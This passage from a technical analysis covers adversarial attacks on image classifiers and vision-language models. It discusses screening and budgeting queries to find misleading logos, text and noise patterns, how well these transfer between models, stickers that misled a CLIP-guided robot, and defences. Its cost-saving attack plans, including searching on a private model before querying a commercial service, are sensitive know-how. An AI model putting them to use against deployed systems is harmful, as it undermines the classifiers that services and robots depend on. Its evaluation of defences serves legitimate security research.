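| 30 | 15 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 979 | 323 |

The attacker needs the fewest requests overall with screens of one to five requests. Longer screens increase the total because they add more requests than they save in confirmation tests, but even a 30-request screen needs far fewer than no screen. The bump at two requests comes from rounding. A 50% threshold requires one success out of two, which is easy to reach by luck, but two out of three when the screen has three requests.

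The screens that use the fewest requests also lose the most good candidates. A three-request screen loses 16% of candidates with a true success rate of 75%. Like a proxy's low recall, this loss matters far more to a developer who wants a full list of weaknesses than to an attacker. Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off. Requiring six successes out of eight instead of four lowers the cost by 17% for Gemini and 27% for Grok, but it loses 32% of candidates with a true success rate of 75%.

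### Bandit methods in recent attacks

Since 2025, several groups have applied bandit methods directly to attacks on language models, mostly to choose among a few general approaches. *Red-Bandit* (2025) learns which style of attack works best on a given model, and does better than an earlier method when the budget allows enough exploration. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a competition entry that tests its strategies in a probing stage before the scored rounds. Choosing among a few strategies is much easier than choosing among thousands of finished artifacts, because each strategy can be tested many times.

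Searches for individual artifacts still tend to give every candidate the same number of tests, as Qraitem and colleagues do with their graphics. In the attack on Jev, Liu and colleagues score every suffix on ten documents and run a separate confirmation step only when the best suffix seems to have succeeded. They mention an earlier attack that uses Jev's probabilities to guide the search, but that attack makes a separate text for each input.

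Their search could probably include a screen. If it tested each generation's 64 new suffixes on three documents and only the best 16 on the other seven, the roughly 33,000 suffixes in the nine searches would take about 157,000 queries instead of 330,000. The screen would discard some good suffixes, and nobody has measured how much that would slow the search.

A confirmation step can also check the wrong thing. *VisualJevBench* (2026), which attacks models like Jev with altered images, keeps a successful image only if the model answers wrongly at least twice in up to three tests of the same image and question. This removes some images that succeeded by chance, although an image that causes a wrong answer 30% of the time would still pass about 22% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't show whether the same alteration would work on other images, so a search for universal artifacts has to confirm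 them on new inputs.

### Four strategies with the same budget

The table compares strategies that each have 10,240 queries to find the best logo in the pool of 1,024. One logo has an 80% success rate, 23 have a 60% rate, and the other 1,000 have a 20% rate. The figures assume independent tests.

| Strategy | Tests per logo | Chance of choosing the best logo | Main way of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
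| Equal allocation | 10 for all | 28% | A runner-up scores as high or higher by luck |
| Proxy filter that keeps 102 logos | 100 for those kept | 99% of the chance that the filter keeps it | The proxy ranks it too low |
| Successive halving | 1 to 1,023 | 85% | It fails its only test in the first round |
| Screen, then confirm | 5 for all, then about 68 more for survivors | 89% | It fails the screen, or a runner-up beats it in the final test |

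The last strategy tests each logo on five faces and keeps those that succeed on at least three. About 75 logos survive, and the best logo is among them 94% of the time. The strategy then divides the remaining 5,120 queries among the survivors. It does slightly better than halving because it never eliminates a logo after a single test. A version of halving with more tests in the first round would remove much of the difference.

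The proxy filter could be the best or the worst of the four. It beats screening if it keeps the best logo more than about 91% of the time, and it does worse than equal allocation if it keeps that logo less than about 29% of the time. It also requires 1,024 extra runs to compute the embeddings. Measuring a filter's recall takes queries too, whereas a searcher can calculate a screen's error rates in advance.

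Screening also does better when the strong logos are far better than all the others, though equal allocation is still a reasonable choice in that case if the searcher wants only one of them. In the larger pool of 87,000 logos, with 100 at 80% and the rest at 20%, equal allocation with ten tests per logo takes 870,000 queries and finds 68 of the strong logos, along with seven flukes. Screening every logo on five faces takes 435,000 queries, and about 5,130 logos succeed on at least three of them. Testing these on 40 new faces each brings the total to about 640,000 queries. Keeping those that succeed on at least half of the new faces finds about 94 of the 100 strong logos and lets a fluke through in about one search in ten.

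## Whether a measured effect carries over to new inputs, models and placements

A search measures an artifact's success on one classifier, with one kind of picture and one way of adding the artifact. The same artifact can be much less effective under other conditions. For example, a logo that misleads CLIP might work less well when it is pasted at half the size onto a different kind of photograph and tested on a model not used in the search.

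### Overfitting to the search set

Choosing from a fixed bank of logos limits how closely the result can fit the search images. A program that adjusts every pixel has far more freedom, so it can fit quirks of those images that don't recur in others. As a rough comparison, for a ten-point margin and a 5% risk, the union bound requires 754 images to cover 87,000 logos and 1,731 inputs to cover all 27 trillion three-word phrases. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If noise can move each value up or down by a fixed amount, there are $2^{150{,}528}$ possible patterns, and covering them all would take 5.2 million images.

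Real searches need far fewer because they explore only a tiny part of this space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to search for noise patterns. Across the six networks they tested, the patterns were at most 2.4 percentage points less effective on new images than on the search images.

Smaller search sets have given very mixed results. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) trained a neural network to produce the noise. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) built a striped pattern using only the classifier's labels. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) combined noise with a slight warping of the picture. All these experiments counted any wrong label as a success.

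| Study | Classifier | Search images | Images per class | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 500 | 0.5 | over 30% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 10,000 | 10 | 78.9% |
| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101 | 50 | 5 | 17.1% |
| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | VGG16 | 32 | 0.03 | over 50% |
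| Wu and colleagues | VGG16 | 500 | 0.5 | 77.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 500 | 0.5 | over 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 1,000 | 1 | over 95% |

The ResNet-101 experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. The others use ImageNet, which has 1,000.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the classifiers. With 500 images, the striped patterns fooled VGG16 77.4% of the time, ResNet50 40.9% and GoogLeNet 34.6%. The GoogLeNet figure is close to what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got from the same number of images with a very different method. So the success with 32 images is probably due largely to VGG16 being easy to fool.

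The effect also depends on how strong the noise is allowed to be. With 1,000 images and the warp, Zhang and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet about 80% of the time when the noise could change each colour value by up to 3% of its range, and over 95% of the time when the limit was 4%. Without the warp, they needed about 4,000 images to reach 80% at the 4% limit.

The studies also measure success differently. Hayes and Danezis report the classifier's error rate. Their ResNet-101 already misclassified 6.25% of unaltered pictures, so only about 11 points of the 17.1% are an effect of the alteration. Wu and colleagues count only pictures the classifier originally got right.

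In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues found that noise lowered the accuracy of the Inception-V3 network much more once the search images outnumbered ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The other results don't fit a general threshold of one image per class. On CIFAR-10, using 50 images, or five per class, achieved little. On ImageNet, using 32 images, which covered at most 32 classes, fooled VGG16 more than half the time. None of these studies varied the number of classes while keeping everything else the same.

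A later comparison, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), suggests that a good method needs few images. On ResNet-50, 100 images were enough for high success rates, both for causing any error and for producing the label "grey owl". Noise made from COCO, a different photograph collection, usually worked about as well on ImageNet as noise made from ImageNet. Of the six ways of optimising a fixed pattern, only one did clearly worse with COCO, and its average success fell from 88% to 78%.

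All these networks learned a fixed list of classes, so the figures may not apply to CLIP. The 2025 web-artifact study covers CLIP-type models, and its success rates level off after a few images, but its search was limited to a fixed pool. The suffixes for Jev are a closer parallel because a program constructed them. With ten training documents per suffix, they changed 43% of held-out answers.

Comparing an artifact's success rate on the search images with its rate on new images can show whether more search images would help. An artifact that works on 95% of the search images but 40% of new ones has overfitted, so a larger search set should help. If it works on 40% of both, the artifact's size, the search method or the classifier is more likely to be limiting its success.

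### From one model to another

Transfer figures for faint noise can look impressive because any change of label usually counts as a success. Weng and colleagues also measured how often the noise produced a chosen class. The table gives averages over eight target classes for a fixed pattern, using the optimisation method whose targeted attacks transferred best.

| Noise made on | Tested on | Label changed | Target class returned |
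|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Three other networks | 47.7% | 11.8% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| VGG-19 | Three other networks | 39.5% | 0.8% |

The noise made on VGG-19 still disrupts the other networks, but it almost never makes them predict the intended class, which is what an attacker who wants "senior" or "Japan" needs.

Web artifacts seem to transfer better. Qraitem and colleagues report that artifacts found on one model "retain up to 90% effectiveness" on another, and that success stays fairly high across all the pairs of models they tested. The 90% figure is for the best case, and it could mean either a 90% success rate or 90% of the original rate, which would be 72% for an artifact that succeeded 80% of the time on the first model.

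One likely reason that artifacts carry over between models is that models trained on web captions have all seen words and logos next to the things they refer to. A noise pattern, by contrast, depends on details of one network's internal calculations. But the gender and smiling tasks have only two classes, so any change of label produces the target label. Success on the country task, which has 211 classes, would be stronger evidence that an artifact's meaning carries over.

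Artifacts lost the most effect when they were transferred to SigLIP. When Qraitem and colleagues searched for artifacts on each model directly, SigLIP and LLaVA were about equally vulnerable, so the drop can't be explained just by SigLIP being harder to fool. SigLIP probably has some weaknesses of its own. Artifacts found on CLIP transfer more easily to LLaVA because LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder.

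Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, noise passed between ResNet152 and VGG19 with 93% success one way and 32% the other. (Their table's caption and their discussion disagree about which way is which.)

The measured loss from moving an attack to a new model depends on the baseline. Noise that Hayes and Danezis made on VGG-19 produced an error rate of 66.6% on that model and 61.2% on ResNet-101, which they describe as a drop of just 5.4%. Noise made on ResNet-101 itself produced an error rate of 85.1% there, so an attacker who couldn't search on ResNet-101 would lose about 24 percentage points.

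### When a cheap model can do the searching

Suppose someone wants to attack a commercial service that handles one picture a second. Testing 87,000 logos on ten pictures each through the service would take ten days. They could instead run that search on a private copy of CLIP, then test the best 200 logos on 50 pictures each through the service. The second step would take 10,000 paid queries, or less than three hours.

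The plan works if some of the shortlisted logos also fool the service, even if the two models rank the pool as a whole differently. To check whether the model used for shortlisting helps, the attacker can test 200 random logos from the rest of the pool in the same way. If they do as well as the shortlist, that model didn't help. The score for each set should be the rate at which the service returns the target class, minus the rate at which it does so on unaltered pictures.

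A pattern made on a substitute model can fool the target slightly more often than one made on the target itself. Using 500 images and only the classifier's labels, Wu and colleagues fooled ResNet50 43.1% of the time with a pattern made on VGG16, and 40.9% of the time with one made on ResNet50. An easily fooled model changes its labels more often, which may give this kind of search more information. Making the pattern on the target worked better when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used gradients and 10,000 images. Their pattern made on ResNet-152 fooled that network 84.0% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best pattern made on another network.

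Developers need to be more cautious because searching on a low-compute model can't find weaknesses that only the high-compute model has. If none of the shortlisted logos fools the high-compute model, the other 86,800 remain untested on it. Searching on several low-compute models with different training methods, such as CLIP and SigLIP, would miss fewer of these weaknesses but could still miss some.

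### Position, size and transparency

Pasted text succeeded up to 70% of the time at the top centre, the best position for web artifacts. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the models learned this sensitivity to text near the top from headlines and watermarks. Graphics without text succeeded less often, but their success rate varied less with position.

An artifact placed where it worked in an experiment may fail in use. Many systems crop photographs to a square before classifying them, which can remove a logo from the top of a tall picture. An attacker who doesn't control the cropping might prefer an artifact that works moderately well near the middle.

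Qraitem and colleagues also shrank the artifacts from a tenth of the image size to a fortieth and, separately, reduced their opacity from 100% to 10%. Success fell for every type of artifact, least for text and most for graphics without text. If size means width, the smallest artifacts in a 224-pixel image are less than six pixels wide, too small for most words to be legible.

The main search used large, opaque artifacts, so these results show how well the artifacts it selected still work when they are smaller and more transparent. A search among tiny artifacts might select different ones, since a single bold letter could have a larger effect than "Retirement" once the longer word becomes unreadable.

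### Handwriting and stickers

Pasted text is much easier to test than real notes, which someone has to write and photograph. Iranmanesh and Liu cite evidence that the two give similar results. In SCAM, the benchmark that tested 99 models on handwritten words, attacks with computer-generated text had effects close to those of the handwritten ones. This supports using pasted text to estimate the general threat, although a particular word could be more effective in one form than the other.

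Iranmanesh and Liu tested printed text in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. They placed stickers with the object's name around the rooms and didn't control the viewing angle or how much of a sticker the robot could see. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 test runs (95% Wilson interval 55–78%). In some of these runs, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

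Iranmanesh and Liu selected the 59 runs from a set of 1,199, using only those in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker, because the robot often fails without any attack. They expected the robot's usual object detector to ignore lettering, so they changed the robot's software to let CLIP override the detector's labels. The result therefore applies to robots that rely on CLIP in this way.

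A success rate per run isn't comparable with a success rate per picture, because the robot sees a sticker many times as it moves, and one mistake is enough to put a wrong label on its stored map of the room. If each view independently had a 10% chance of causing that mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in ten views would be 65%. A sticker that rarely works on single photographs could therefore still be dangerous to a robot that keeps such a map.

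### One artifact in many versions

A logo's success rate in one position and at one size can differ greatly from its rate in other positions and at other sizes. Suppose that a logo succeeds on 70% of pictures at the top centre, 40% at the top left, 20% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. The average is 35%, so a report that gives only the top-centre figure makes the logo look twice as effective as it is on average.

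Two measures give a fuller picture. For $n$ pictures and $m$ versions of the artifact, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if version $j$ succeeds on picture $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}, \qquad \text{any version} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\, y_{ij}$$

The average suits an attacker who can't control how the artifact appears, while the second measure suits one who can submit each picture several times and needs only one success. In the example, the second measure is at least 70%, and could be 100% if the artifact works on different pictures in each of the four positions. A tester can't calculate it from the separate success rates, and so has to record the result for every picture and version.

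Both numbers depend on which versions the tester includes. Adding ten nearly invisible versions would lower the average without changing the logo's effect at full size. A comparison of two artifacts is fair only if the tester uses the same set of versions for both.

### Defences that describe or hide the artifact

One defence is to mention the artifact in the captions. If someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog, the caption "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a dog with cat written on it", and the captions for the other classes change in the same way. Because every caption now mentions the lettering, the lettering favours "cat" less. Qraitem and colleagues extended this to logos by adding short descriptions, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". They prompted LLaVA to describe any artifacts itself.

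These prompts lowered success rates by up to 15%, with the smallest drop for graphics without text. Text remained the most effective type. The defence also makes CLIP slower because the captions change with each artifact, so a 211-class task needs 211 new runs of the text encoder per picture.

In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues tested two ways of hiding logos from systems that detect hateful memes. One runs the classifier on ten crops of the picture and averages the scores, since most crops will leave out a logo in a corner. The other uses an object detector to find logos and cover them. Without a defence, pasted logos lowered the accuracy of two of the three systems to close to the 50% expected from guessing. Covering the logos restored more accuracy than cropping did, probably because cropping also cuts off words that make a meme hateful.

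Other defences change how the model handles lettering, and Iranmanesh and Liu describe two. Defense-Prefix adds a learned token before each class name, and Dyslexify switches off the few parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass on information about text. Both work without retraining CLIP, but neither stops every attack. The method of Liu, Ye and colleagues similarly suppresses the parts that pass on information about text. Since these defences target lettering, using them may well make purely pictorial logos stronger relative to lettering.

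### Measuring again after a defence

A defence can change which artifact is best, even if it weakens all of them. For example, if each crop in the ten-crop method is seven-eighths as wide and as tall as the picture, and a logo takes up a tenth of the width, the logo is fully visible in two of the ten crops when it is in the top left corner, but in four when it is at the top centre. A logo that works best in the corner could therefore be more effective than one that works best at the top centre without the defence, but less effective with it.

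Weng and colleagues measured this for faint noise. They made six patterns on an ordinary ResNet-50, each with a different objective, and tested them against several defences. The purifier is a separate network meant to clean the picture before it is classified. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label altered pictures correctly, and style training adds pictures with unusual textures so that the classifier relies more on shape. The table shows the share of labels that each pattern changed.

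| What the noise was optimised to do | No defence | Purifier | Adversarial training | Style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb internal features | 78.5% | 46.5% | 10.5% | 28.8% |
| Make class scores unlike the originals | 94.8% | 23.2% | 12.8% | 74.4% |
| Push another class above the original | 87.3% | 27.9% | 10.5% | 56.0% |
| Lower the original class's probability | 91.8% | 17.9% | 12.6% | 66.2% |
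| Raise the least likely class | 84.8% | 24.1% | 11.7% | 56.0% |
| Lower the original class's score relative to the clean picture | 92.4% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 68.6% |

The weakest pattern on the undefended network is by far the strongest against the purifier. Across the six patterns, the rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.77. It is 0.89 for adversarial training and 0.94 for style training, so these two defences leave the order almost unchanged. Six patterns are a small sample, but they show that a ranking measured on an undefended network doesn't always hold for a defended one.

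Testing a defence only on old artifacts can also make it look better than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on pictures with ten noise patterns added, then made a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. Hayes and Danezis alternated between attack and retraining for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier labelled nearly all the old altered pictures correctly, but by the last round the success of new attacks had fallen by only 25%.

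Shafahi and colleagues got much better results by updating the noise after every small batch of training pictures, so the classifier never trained against a fixed pattern for long. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a newly made attack from 9.2% to 91.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 95.2% to 93.5%. On ImageNet, the same training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%.

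For web graphics, the equivalent of a new attack is to search the bank again with the defence switched on. Unaltered pictures also need retesting, because cropping or new captions can change how often the classifier answers with the target class even without an artifact.

Repeating the full search on ten pictures takes 870,000 queries, or 8.7 million if the defence uses ten crops. A developer could first test 2,000 random logos from outside the old shortlist, which takes 20,000 queries without crops. If the defence has made 100 of the 87,000 logos newly effective, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one. Finding one would be a good reason to repeat the full search, but finding none would not rule out a few dozen newly effective logos.
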